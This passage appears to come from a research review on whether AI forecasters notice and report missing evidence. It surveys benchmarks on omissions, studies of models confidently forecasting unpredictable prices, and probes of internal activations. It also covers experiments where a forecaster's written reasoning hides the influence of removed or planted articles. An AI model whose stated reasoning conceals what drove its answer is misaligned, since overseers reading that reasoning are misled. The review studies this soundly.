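Finding a gap is harder when no label shows where it is. The 2025 benchmark *AbsenceBench* gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 70%. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, each of the three models they tested scored at least 86%.

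Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each missing line. The researchers suggest that the attention mechanism in these models, which relates each piece of text to others, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, as they did when only one fact was missing from an unemployment claim. This task was easier than forecasting because the models could compare the copy with the original, while a forecaster never has a complete file to compare against.

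Newer work suggests that the weakness remains when the task depends on meaning rather than exact wording. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They gave each judge a correct note and a flawed version. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When the flaw was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

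Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, helped. Two versions of this method caught 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of correct notes. The unemployment study used the same idea but found a far larger improvement.

People who ask for recommendations often leave out requirements, and models rarely point this out. *RPCBench* (2026) reports that models detected missing or vague requirements about 10% of the time, compared with 63% to 77% for other kinds of flawed requests.

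An unsupported claim can also keep a model from noticing that a fact is missing. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem doesn't give the price of some items. When the only added detail was that the seller was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total. But when the question assumed an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42 without comment. Similarly, a rumour that the regulator's committee "voted yes last week" might lead a forecaster to use the rumoured result without reporting that the actual one is missing.

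### Applying these results to forecasts

A news summary about the drug in Question B will not include a line reading "committee vote: not supplied", so the forecaster has to use what it knows about how regulators work to notice that the vote is missing. It could adapt the checklist method by listing the steps that lead to an announcement, such as the application, the committee meeting, the vote and the letter. It would then mark each step as one whose result it has seen, one still to come, or one that has probably happened out of public view. Only the last two would be reasons to consider a flag.

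The checklist's 89% accuracy is unlikely to carry over to forecasting. Colorado's adjudicators have an official guide to the facts they need, and drug regulators at least publish their procedures, but a forecaster asked about a private merger negotiation would have to write most of the list from general knowledge. If it left out the step where the decisive evidence lay, carefully checking the other steps would not reveal that the evidence was missing.

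Forecasting also needs a different test for whether a missing fact matters. In the medical cases, a fact was worth asking about if its possible values led to different conclusions. By that standard, almost every forecasting question is undecidable, including the coin toss, because the outcome is unknown. A forecaster should instead ask whether any evidence short of the outcome itself would be decisive. The experiments described so far include no questions that are impossible to settle in advance, so they cannot show whether a model would wrongly say that a coin toss forecast is missing decisive evidence.

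For questions with a missing premise, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rates asking for the missing fact, or giving an answer conditional on it, above a generic refusal. The flag suggested earlier for the drug is a conditional answer because it gives a forecast for each possible decision.

The proportion of cases with gaps matters too, because when gaps are rare, avoiding false flags can be worth more than finding every gap. More than half of the unemployment questions had a critical fact missing, but decisive hidden evidence may be much rarer among the questions people ask a forecaster. In the earlier example, ten of 100 questions involve a letter, each enquiry costs 10 and each letter found is worth 45. If the forecaster flagged real gaps as often as GPT 5.2 recognised incomplete unemployment cases with the extra instructions, and raised false flags as often as GPT 5.2 got complete cases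 wrong, it would flag nine letters and about 29 other questions, for a profit of about 27. With Gemini 3's rates, it would find only 6.5 letters on average but raise only about 11 false flags, for a profit of about 120.

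## Controlled experiments that alter a forecaster's evidence

Forecasting questions remain uncertain even when no document is missing, but researchers can change the evidence and see what happens to the forecast. They have added data with no predictive value, deleted news articles, supplied fresh news and hidden the end of a video.

### Adding data that cannot help

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether models would admit that a question was unpredictable. In the main experiment, Aggarwal asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss for anyone with only public information. The 40 cases all came after the models' training data ended, and were balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. The prompt cast the model as an analyst helping a client. The model could give a directional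 forecast with a probability, search the web for information up to the present day, or decline on the grounds that no tool or analysis could reliably settle the question. Aggarwal counted any forecast as a "commitment", whatever its probability.

| Evidence in the prompt | Responses that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and the price ten days earlier | 14.8% |
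| A full panel of market data | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel, but for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel listed technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes, but these did not help. Forecasts that followed a full panel had a Brier score of 0.281 (lower is better), worse than the 0.25 the models would have scored by always answering 50%.

A separate run with 24 price questions tested whether the figures had to be real to prompt forecasts. Models made forecasts 24.5% of the time when given a short panel, with recent prices and two indicators, and 37.6% of the time when given a full one. When Aggarwal replaced the full panel's six technical indicators with values from an earlier date, the rate was 38.3%. When he replaced everything except the asset's name, it was 36.8%. The similar rates aren't surprising, because the models had no way to detect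 the invented figures and the real ones were almost no help in predicting the price's direction. The models' mistake was to treat any such panel as a reason to forecast. In a test of seven models on cryptocurrency prices, the forecast rate also rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

The models behind these averages differed widely. In the run with invented figures, three Anthropic models accounted for most of the effect. With the full panel instead of the short one, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a forecast 62.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from zero to 45.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 from zero to 12.5%. Three other models nearly always gave a forecast and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. The change of panel had only a weak effect on the remaining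 two. The rates also varied between sets of questions. On another set, about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Haiku never gave a forecast with a full panel and Opus gave one 86% of the time.

The weather questions are the weakest part of the study. They were about rain ten days ahead, and the full panel included a rain probability from meteorological models, which have some skill at that range. A model that was given 24% on the panel and answered 24% was probably right, but the study counted it as committing to an answer on an unknowable question. Weather also showed the largest jump of the three subjects, to 55.7%.

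### Recognising an unpredictable question

The models could usually identify the price questions as unpredictable when prompted to consider it. Aggarwal added an instruction to classify the question's knowability before choosing an action. With the full panel, the models classified the uncertainty as irreducible 90% of the time. Across the bare and full-panel prompts, they gave a forecast in only 4 of the 910 responses with that classification. The instruction cut the overall forecasting rate with a full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

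The models also read the panels correctly. In the cryptocurrency, sport and weather tests, Aggarwal included questions whose answers were in the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, and the models got 858 of 859 answers right.

Giving a forecast was less clearly a mistake. For a coin toss, "50%" is a correct and useful answer, and many of the commitments were close to 50%. With the full panel, the stated probabilities were on average 7.7 points away from 50%, up from 4.7 with the bare question. If Aggarwal had counted only forecasts at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%. A client who understands "55%" as nearly a coin toss is little worse off for having the forecast.

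A client who trades on the predicted direction of the price could lose more. The price rose only 35% of the time when the models' forecast chance of a rise was 55% to 65%, and 67% of the time when it was 35% to 45%. This pattern may be specific to the period, since the forecasts mostly extended recent trends and all the models faced the same 40 cases.

The option to decline would also be wrong for Question B, about the drug, because it had the model tell the client that no tool or analysis could settle the matter, when the regulator's letter would very nearly settle it. Some of Aggarwal's questions may have been more like the drug question than the coin question. A company's executives may already have seen the results that will move its share price next week, and a team may know about an injury it has not announced. The study establishes that the price questions were hard to predict from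 public evidence, but it does not rule out that someone had better evidence.

### Training a small model to decline

Since the models could recognise unpredictable questions but often answered them anyway, Aggarwal tried to train one to decline them. The training used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases included a detailed but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases whose panel settled the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

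On the original 40 share-price cases, the trained model never gave a forecast, whatever the evidence, though with so few cases its true forecasting rate could be as high as 9%. It also answered every question that the data settled. For the other subjects, Aggarwal took the percentage of unknowable questions the model declined and subtracted the percentage of answerable questions it declined. A perfect model scores 100, and a model that declines everything or nothing scores zero. Across six independent training runs, scores ranged from 62 to 100 on cryptocurrency, 83 to 100 on sport and 75 to 100 on weather.

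The habit depended on the prompt's format. When the prompt asked only for a decision and a probability, with no space for reasoning, the first trained model scored 54 on cryptocurrency, 4 on sport and −8 on weather. Accuracy on answerable questions, which had been at least 89% in every run, fell to between 46% and 78%. The models trained on all 540 cases still seldom gave forecasts under this format. Many instead asked for a web search, which could not reveal a future price.

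A variant trained on 516 of the cases did worse. In one of its four runs, it gave a forecast on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions, with probabilities that averaged 18.5 percentage points away from 50%. Those forecasts were more confident than the original 12 models' forecasts.

Training also worsened the model's calibration. Every answerable case in the training set had a target of either 90% or 10%, so the model had no examples of moderate confidence. Under the restrictive format, its answers to answerable questions had an average confidence of 84% but were right 57% of the time. This matters more for a forecaster than for Aggarwal's analyst, because a forecaster that learned to decline but became less calibrated would be worse at its main job.

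### Removing news articles

A real forecaster's evidence is mostly text, and a user would look in its written reasoning for a warning that evidence is missing. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecast probability. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting that receives a question and usually five news articles. It replies with its reasoning, a short answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

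Researchers removed one article at a time from the evidence for 354 questions, ran each prompt three times, and compared the average probability with that from the full set. Of 1,303 removals, 460 moved the probability by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would have from rerunning the original prompt, so a user reading both explanations would have had little sign that the missing article mattered.

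This measure compares the wording of the explanations, so it could miss a changed argument expressed in similar words. With only three runs per prompt, some of the five-point shifts may also be due to chance. Even so, a forecaster that does not report which of its articles affected its forecast may be no better at reporting which missing articles would affect it.

Adding false evidence had a more visible effect. The researchers inserted one misleading article into each of 489 prompts. The forecaster adopted the article's claim and cited it in 81% of cases, mentioned the article but resisted it in 15%, and adopted the claim without mentioning the source in only 2.5%. Aggarwal's invented panels also changed what models did, but in this experiment a reader could usually trace the influence.

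Depending on the question set, the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Articles can mention an answer before the event, for instance by listing the candidates for a post. Part of the gap is probably because well-covered questions are easier, so adding the right article to a hard question might not raise accuracy by the full 60 points or so.

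Some of the questions without useful articles closely resemble the sealed letter. One was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would first appear in court, and the search had returned nothing. The people arranging the hearing would know the venue, and the court would eventually list it. A good forecaster would give its best guess and say that the court could confirm the venue.

### What a probe can detect

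Sarfati and colleagues also looked inside the model for information missing from its written answer. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something about the model or its answer, without changing the model. To build one, they ran the forecaster on thousands of past questions, recorded its activations, and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. They then trained the probe to estimate the probability that an answer was correct.

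The probe's estimates were better calibrated than the forecaster's stated probabilities. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. When the forecaster assigned a probability of 93% to its answer, it was right about 70% of the time. Probes reduced the error more for two general-purpose models, from 0.287 to 0.054 in one and from 0.255 to 0.102 in the other.

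But on Eternis-Forecaster the probe was no better than the stated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, though it did correct the forecaster's exaggeration. Given one right answer and one wrong one, both measures ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time.

A probe like this does not identify missing evidence, because its training labels record only whether the forecaster's answer was right. The forecaster would be right about half the time on both the coins and the letters, so a perfect probe would give 50% for both. A low estimate might mean that the event is random, that the forecaster misread an article, or that someone else has the answer. Detecting the third case would require training examples labelled by whether decisive evidence existed elsewhere, which cannot be determined from outcomes alone.

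In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a model's internal signals to estimate its epistemic uncertainty, which they define as the gap between the model and an ideal version of it given the same question and document. For questions about a supplied document, they extract signals of whether the model relies on the document, understands it, and answers honestly. An ideal model given the public file on the drug would also answer 50%, so the gap could be zero even though the letter was missing. Their method is therefore better suited to detecting poor use of the evidence a model has than to detecting missing evidence.

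Sarfati and colleagues suggest another signal that might at least direct a search. They ran a larger version of their forecaster without reasoning and measured how widely it spread its probability over different answers. It was right about 56% of the time on the third of questions with the least spread, and 13% of the time on the third with the most. They propose sending the high-spread questions to a search step, but did not test this. The articles contained the correct answer for only 5% of the high-spread questions and 16% of the low-spread ones. For a yes-or-no question at 50%, the spread would be the same for the coin and the letter.

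### Responding to evidence when it arrives

When a forecaster flags how far missing evidence would move its forecast, it is also predicting its own behaviour. That prediction will be wrong if the forecaster responds badly to the evidence.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built EvolveCast, a test of how models change their forecasts when given news. They paired Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 examples. They had each model forecast the event with and without the article, then compared the change in its forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period. They tested six small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters).

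The best model's stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed still when the crowd's did, only 35% of the time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too weakly to news. When the researchers asked models directly whether an article should raise, lower or not change the forecast, the best model scored 49%. The same model scored 44% when it also received all the earlier articles. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt did not help measurably.

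The design probably makes the models look worse than they are. They had to answer on a scale of 1 to 10, so they could not move from 60% to 63%. The researchers also chose each article by matching it to a comment on Metaculus, and the crowd's forecast may have moved for some reason other than the article. These results don't show that the leading forecasters of 2026 update as poorly as these small models, but any forecaster's developer could run the same comparison.

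Coin tosses allow a cleaner test of resilience because the correct forecast can be calculated exactly. If all biases of a coin are equally likely to begin with, a forecaster who has seen one head in two tosses should raise the forecast of heads from 50% to 60% after one more head. After 20 heads in 40 tosses, one more head should raise it from 50% to only about 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured resilience in nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model some past coin tosses, then 16 new ones, and calculated from the change in its estimate how many tosses the old evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 past tosses are worth 64, whether they appear as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. Across the models, the list was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the count between 9 and 151. The largest models were no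 closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, the value was between 58 and 67 for both formats.

So how firmly these models hold a forecast depends partly on how the evidence is written. A forecaster that summarises its search results before answering, as many do, might react differently to the regulator's decision from one that keeps the full articles, even if both start at 50%. Writing out the counts helped, which suggests that having the forecaster list what its number rests on before it says how far new evidence would move it could be a partial remedy, although news is harder to reduce to a tally than coin tosses are.

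### Hidden and unpredictable outcomes in videos

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026), an experiment with simulated physics, comes closest to directly comparing the coin and the letter. It uses 1,404 matched pairs, each with one version that a model could answer from the video and one that it could not. In 202 pairs, a wall hid the outcome in the unanswerable version. In another 500, the video stopped before a chaotic process, such as dice tumbling or a ball bouncing through pegs, had finished. The remaining 702 kept the complete video but asked something it could not answer, such as a question about a ball of a colour that never appears.

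The wall is much like the sealed envelope, since a camera on the other side would show what happened. The dice are more like the coin, because the simulation fixes how they will land but the result depends on details too fine to see in the video.

Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models that accept images or video. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, the best model abstained on 49% of the unanswerable versions. Telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient made them abstain on many more of these versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 30% to 83%, while its rate on answerable versions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%.

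Which kind of gap was easier to notice varied by model. Without the extra instruction, GPT-5 Pro abstained on 24% of the videos with a wall and 0.4% of the unfinished ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 15% and 24%, respectively. A single abstention score would hide this difference.

The researchers then trained probes on three models whose internals they could inspect. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on the unfinished videos ranked an unanswerable wall video above an answerable one 88% of the time, and a probe trained on the wall videos did the same for unfinished videos 76% of the time. The results were nearly as good on videos where the model had confidently made up an answer. The activations therefore contained information about whether a video was answerable, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found much the same for unsolvable text problems.

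To check whether this information could affect the answer, they calculated the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable videos and added it to the model's activations as it responded, a technique called steering. This raised Qwen's abstention rate on answerable videos from 11% to 54% when the prompt invited abstention, but only from zero to 1% when it didn't. In the other two models, the effect of steering depended less on the prompt or not at all.

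In Qwen3-VL-8B, the activation pattern for the unfinished videos was almost unrelated to the pattern for the walls, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Patterns from the wall scenes, together with patterns from badly posed questions about those scenes, raised abstention on other scenes to 75%, compared with 15% for patterns from the chaotic scenes. A model may therefore represent "something is hidden" differently from "this has not happened yet", and a flag depends on something like that distinction.

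A simpler explanation for part of this is that a wall is visible in the picture, while nothing in an unfinished video marks what is missing. The wall pattern partly resembled the pattern for badly posed questions about complete videos, so it cannot represent only the sight of a wall. But the probes learned to separate answerable videos from unanswerable ones, not hidden outcomes from unpredictable ones, and the benchmark rewards "I don't know" for both.

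### Unknowable, or known to someone else

Aggarwal's study includes a small test of whether the trained 3-billion-parameter model was simply declining anything in the future tense. He wrote 54 unanswerable questions about the present, classing 15 as matters of chance and 39 as matters of missing information. One asked whether a fair die, already rolled and covered, had shown at least 6. The model declined all 54. This was correct by the study's rules, but the model treated a die that someone could uncover like an outcome that nobody could check, and its training had given it no reason to distinguish them.

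A toy experiment shows that a model can learn to treat questions with fixed but unknown answers differently from questions with random answers. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a model of about 100 million parameters on made-up yes-or-no questions. Each question began with a marker that showed whether its answer had been drawn once and then fixed, like the contents of a letter, or was random, like a coin toss. Sometimes the prompt also included the same question with an answer. The model changed its prediction in response to that answer when the question was marked as fixed and ignored it when the question was marked as random. This is the right way to treat random questions, because an earlier coin toss doesn't help predict the next one. However, the model also trusted wrong answers to the fixed questions, and it relied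 on the marker to tell the two kinds apart, whereas a forecaster would have to infer the kind from the question itself.

Real forecasting systems usually respond to a label of insufficient evidence by searching more. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) describes a forecaster of armed conflict that sorts its uncertainty into seven types, each with a fixed response. For example, it requests more sources when it labels the uncertainty "insufficient evidence" and explores alternative forecasts when it labels it "model ambiguity". If the decisive evidence were a secret ceasefire negotiation, "insufficient evidence" would be accurate, but the search would probably find nothing, so the forecaster would need to say that decisive evidence may lie outside its inputs.

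No published experiment appears to have given an AI forecaster pairs of questions with the same public evidence and the same correct probability that differ only in whether someone already has the answer. Such an experiment would not be hard to build. Suppose one visa lottery draws its winners on Monday and publishes them on Friday, and another draws them live on Friday. If a tenth of applicants win in each, the right forecast on Wednesday for any applicant is 10% in both. Only the forecast for the first lottery should say that decisive evidence lies outside the forecaster's inputs, because the organisers already have the list of winners.

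The experimenter could score the forecaster by subtracting the share of live draws it flagged from the share of completed draws it flagged. A forecaster that flagged everything or nothing would score zero. The experimenter could also offer to sell the forecaster a look at the organisers' records on Wednesday. This would test the same thing through the forecaster's actions, since the records are worth buying only if the draw has already taken place.

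This test would be fairly easy if the prompt stated the day of the draw. A harder version would name a real lottery and leave the forecaster to recall or look up the day.

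## Experiments on naming the evidence that would matter

To name the missing evidence in a flag, a forecaster has to find a crux, a subquestion whose answer would change the forecast on the main question. For Question B, "Has the committee voted to approve the drug?" is a crux, while "How many people sit on the committee?" almost certainly isn't.

### Scoring a crux by the market's reaction

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested whether models can find cruxes for real forecasting questions. They took 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a Yes contract serves as a probability. For each question, they randomly picked a window of up to 30 days and gave eight models the same news articles from before the window opened, without web search. Each model wrote one crux that should have an answer before the window closed. An AI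 agent then searched the news for the answer and the time it became public, and another agent checked the times. A crux scored higher the more the average market price changed from the 24 hours before the answer became public to the 24 hours after.

One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models proposed cruxes that a suspect's arrest would resolve. When French authorities announced two arrests on October 25, the market price rose from about 24% to about 43%.

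The value of information is an average over every answer a crux might have, so calculating it takes the probability of each answer and the forecast that would follow each one. A market reveals only one branch. The police did arrest someone, so nobody knows where the price would have gone if the window had closed without an arrest. Dai and colleagues get around this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the price moves from p to p′, the crux scores

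KL = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

in bits. Suppose the regulator's letter moves a price from 0.50 to 0.95. The first term is 0.95 × log₂ 1.9 = 0.880 and the second is 0.05 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.166, so the score is 0.714 bits. A fall from 0.50 to 0.05 gives the same score, which is also the letter's value of information.

A single score equals the letter's value in this example only because the price started at 50% and the two possible moves were the same size. If the price starts at 80% and the letter would still move it to 95% or 5%, the letter must have a five-in-six chance of reading "approved". The rise to 95% scores 0.14 bits and the fall to 5% scores 1.94 bits. Neither is close to the letter's true value of 0.44 bits, which is the average of five scores of 0.14 and one of 1.94. The method can therefore grade a model over many cruxes but can't grade an individual crux.

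The averaging works only if the price before an answer equals the average price after it, as it should for rational traders. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 pairs of prices and found no systematic drift. They could have replaced the KL score with the fall in entropy, which has the same average but can be negative for a single crux. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%, the KL score is 0.737 bits, but entropy rises by 0.531 bits even though the news was informative.

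### A narrow lead over random timing

The table compares the models with a random-timing baseline and a hindsight figure. The baseline is the average score over every hour in the window, which is what a crux would be expected to get if its answer arrived at a random time. The hindsight figure uses the score from the best hour in each window.

| | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
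| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Five weaker models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| Random timing | 0.007 |
| Best hour in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the tests made no correction for comparing eight models. Scores correlated at 0.90 with an index of general capability that combines more than 50 benchmarks. That correlation is strong, but it rests on eight models, the weakest of which was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dai and colleagues left out newer models because they might have learned the answers in training. If the relationship holds, the leading models of late 2026 should do better.

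If every price started at 50%, a typical score of 0.016 bits would mean a price move of about seven points, and 0.007 bits a move of about five. The real average moves were smaller, at 2.7 points for Opus and 1.9 for random timing, because a few large moves account for much of each average score. For example, when the Korean pop group NewJeans announced its return after a long contract dispute, four models' cruxes scored 0.50 bits each on whether the group would perform again in 2025. That question supplied about 13% of GPT-5.4's total over 293 questions. Opus's crux, whether the group would appeal a court ruling, scored 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's average score runs from 0.009 to 0.023 bits, so even the leader's margin over random timing is uncertain.

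The scoring method misses much of a crux's potential value, so I would not conclude from this that models are nearly useless at finding cruxes.

About 64% of the cruxes resolved to No because nothing had happened by the deadline. Suppose a crux is whether the regulator will call an extra meeting within 30 days. Traders see each day pass without a meeting, so by the deadline they have little left to learn, and the price hardly moves in the 24 hours that count.

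A crux can also score too low because the market reacted to an earlier event. On the Louvre question, DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days after the arrests, when traders had already reacted, and the crux scored 0.002 bits. A nearly identical crux about the arrest scored 0.135 bits. Unrelated news can make a score too high, because a crux gets credit for any price move that coincides with its answer.

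Dai and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the timing of price moves. They gave three small AI forecasters a crux together with its eventual answer. Opus's cruxes lowered the average Brier score (lower is better) from 0.198 to 0.176, and cruxes from all eight models helped at least slightly. The best cruxes therefore contained useful information, though the improvement of 0.022 is small compared with the 0.2025 that the regulator's letter would bring. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped less than their price moves suggested. Many of them concerned public statements of intent, which can move a market without revealing much about the outcome.

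A comparison with final outcomes is less encouraging. The answer to the crux was Yes for 32.4% of the events that eventually happened and 29.5% of those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. For the top three models, the difference was 11 or 12 percentage points. But this measure counts every Yes as evidence that the main event will happen, so it undervalues cruxes for which a Yes makes the event less likely, such as whether NewJeans would appeal.

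### Cruxes from people

Researchers can also get both branches by asking people what they would believe in each case. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would substantially change their estimates, then turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

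McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of the uncertainty about the main question that its answer would remove on average. The best interview question, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response, scored 6.34%. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. By comparison, the regulator's letter would remove 71% of the entropy in Question B.

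The comparison was fairly easy to win because nobody had written the platform questions as cruxes for extinction. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which can't be checked until 2030. The study shows that deliberately looking for cruxes produces better ones than picking popular questions, but it doesn't show whether people are better at this than models. CruxBench has no human baseline either.

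People also disagreed about which questions were cruxes. The superforecasters put more value on questions about concrete harms from AI, and the experts on questions about its capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning it with human aims. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports a similar split in a related project that paired sceptics with people worried about AI. The worried group's top cruxes tended to concern alignment, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. A fact that would change one forecaster's mind may not change another's, so a forecaster has to know something about its own reasoning to name its own cruxes.

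### Predicting where repeated forecasts will disagree

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could list the cruxes in forecasting an event before seeing any of the forecasts. They ran a forecaster many times on the same event and counted a subquestion as a crux if the runs disagreed on it and the answer could have changed their conclusion.

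The main data came from 59 games in the 2026 American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano forecast each game nine times. Each team had three scouting reports, and each forecast used a different pair of reports, one per team. The same model, given all six reports but none of the forecasts, listed the questions on which it expected the forecasts to disagree. It then compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which they actually disagreed.

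To compare the lists, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each and pooled them. Another model scored every pair on whether answering one would also answer the other, and software grouped the close matches. A group counted as shared if it contained cruxes from both lists. The researchers then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted the shared groups again as a baseline. They needed this baseline because group sizes limit how many groups can be shared. A group of one can't be shared, and a group of two has about a 51% chance of containing one crux from each list after shuffling.

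In the basketball games, 13.4% of groups were shared, compared with 39.2% after shuffling, and the percentage was below the game's own baseline in 55 of the 59 games. Reber and colleagues also used 15 events from Metaculus, with 29 or 30 forecasts of each. For these events, 39.9% of groups were shared, compared with 70.9% after shuffling.

The predicted and actual lists overlapped less than the shuffled baseline, which means that they differ systematically. It doesn't mean that the predictions were worse than random guesses, because shuffling shows how much the lists would overlap if both came from the same pool of questions. A list of arbitrary questions about basketball would probably have matched even less. Two random halves of the list of actual disagreements overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and actual lists did, so a closer match was possible.

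### Why the lists might differ

Some of the gap reflects a difference in available information more than a lack of self-knowledge. On the Metaculus events, each forecast drew on its own web searches, while the model predicting the cruxes had only the text of the question. When the question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, that model predicted disagreement about the company's cash. The forecasts also disagreed about the significance of a rival airline's bankruptcy and about a financial risk score, both of which came from the searches. The predicting model could have named those only from its training knowledge.

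The basketball games avoid this problem because the predicting model had read every report. But the forecasts were not made from all the reports, so two of them could disagree merely because one report included a statistic that another left out. A model reading all the reports would have no reason to regard that statistic as disputed. In the basketball prompt that Reber and colleagues quote, the model is also asked where "reasonable analysts" would take opposing positions, which isn't quite the same as being asked where its own forecasts would disagree.

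The predicted cruxes were also vaguer than the actual disagreements. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while the actual disagreement between two forecasts was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. About 91% of the actual disagreements involved a specific value, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap between the overlap and the baseline narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so vague wording isn't the whole explanation.

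Two limits are harder to assess. The overlap counts every crux equally, so missing a trivial disagreement lowers it as much as missing one that would reverse the forecast. The researchers also chose the matching method by how well it agreed with another language model, on a sample where only three matching pairs came from different lists. Three other models showed gaps in the same direction on the basketball games, of 7 to 16 points, but most of the models in the study were small. It is not known how well a leading model of late 2026 would anticipate its own disagreements.

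Models identified cruxes much better after reading a finished forecast than when predicting them. When a model listed the cruxes of one basketball forecast after reading it, 18.8% of groups were shared, against a baseline of 25.1%. On the Metaculus events, there was no significant gap. A single forecast still missed many of the disagreements that appeared across all nine. If a forecaster reports what its number depends on, it should therefore do so after its reasoning, and preferably after several runs. Comparing all nine basketball forecasts cost an estimated six to eight cents per game, which is cheap for an important decision.

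### Three senses in which a fact can matter

These experiments measure different things, and a missing-evidence flag needs something that neither CruxBench nor Reber and colleagues measure directly. The table illustrates these differences with the drug in Question B.

| What the fact would do | Example for the drug | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's reasoning | Whether a side effect in the trial was serious | Compare repeated forecasts |
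| Move the market | A news report that the committee is divided | Compare prices before and after |
| Settle the question | The regulator's letter | Check what the letter contained and what happened |

A fact can affect a model's reasoning, move the market or settle the question, and it can do one of these without the others. Aggarwal's models gave more forecasts when they had a panel of useless market data, so a model's reasoning can depend on facts with almost no bearing on the outcome. A false rumour of approval could move the market for a day. The letter would settle the question, but it doesn't affect the market or the model while it is sealed.

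Comparing repeated forecasts would probably miss the letter, because every run lacks the same information about the decision, so the forecasts would not differ over it. Reber and colleagues make the same point about Frontier's cash, which would not count as a crux if every forecast relied on the same belief about it.

CruxBench would miss the letter for a different reason. Its cruxes have to resolve at least three days before the main question, but the regulator opens the letter only when it announces the decision. The committee's vote could qualify if the result leaked early enough. If it never leaked, the agent looking for the answer would find nothing, and the crux would score zero, as every unresolvable crux does. This rule stops models from gaining by asking vague questions, but it also penalises them for naming private evidence. In a sample of 50 unresolvable cruxes, half failed because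 the necessary data were unavailable or not detailed enough.

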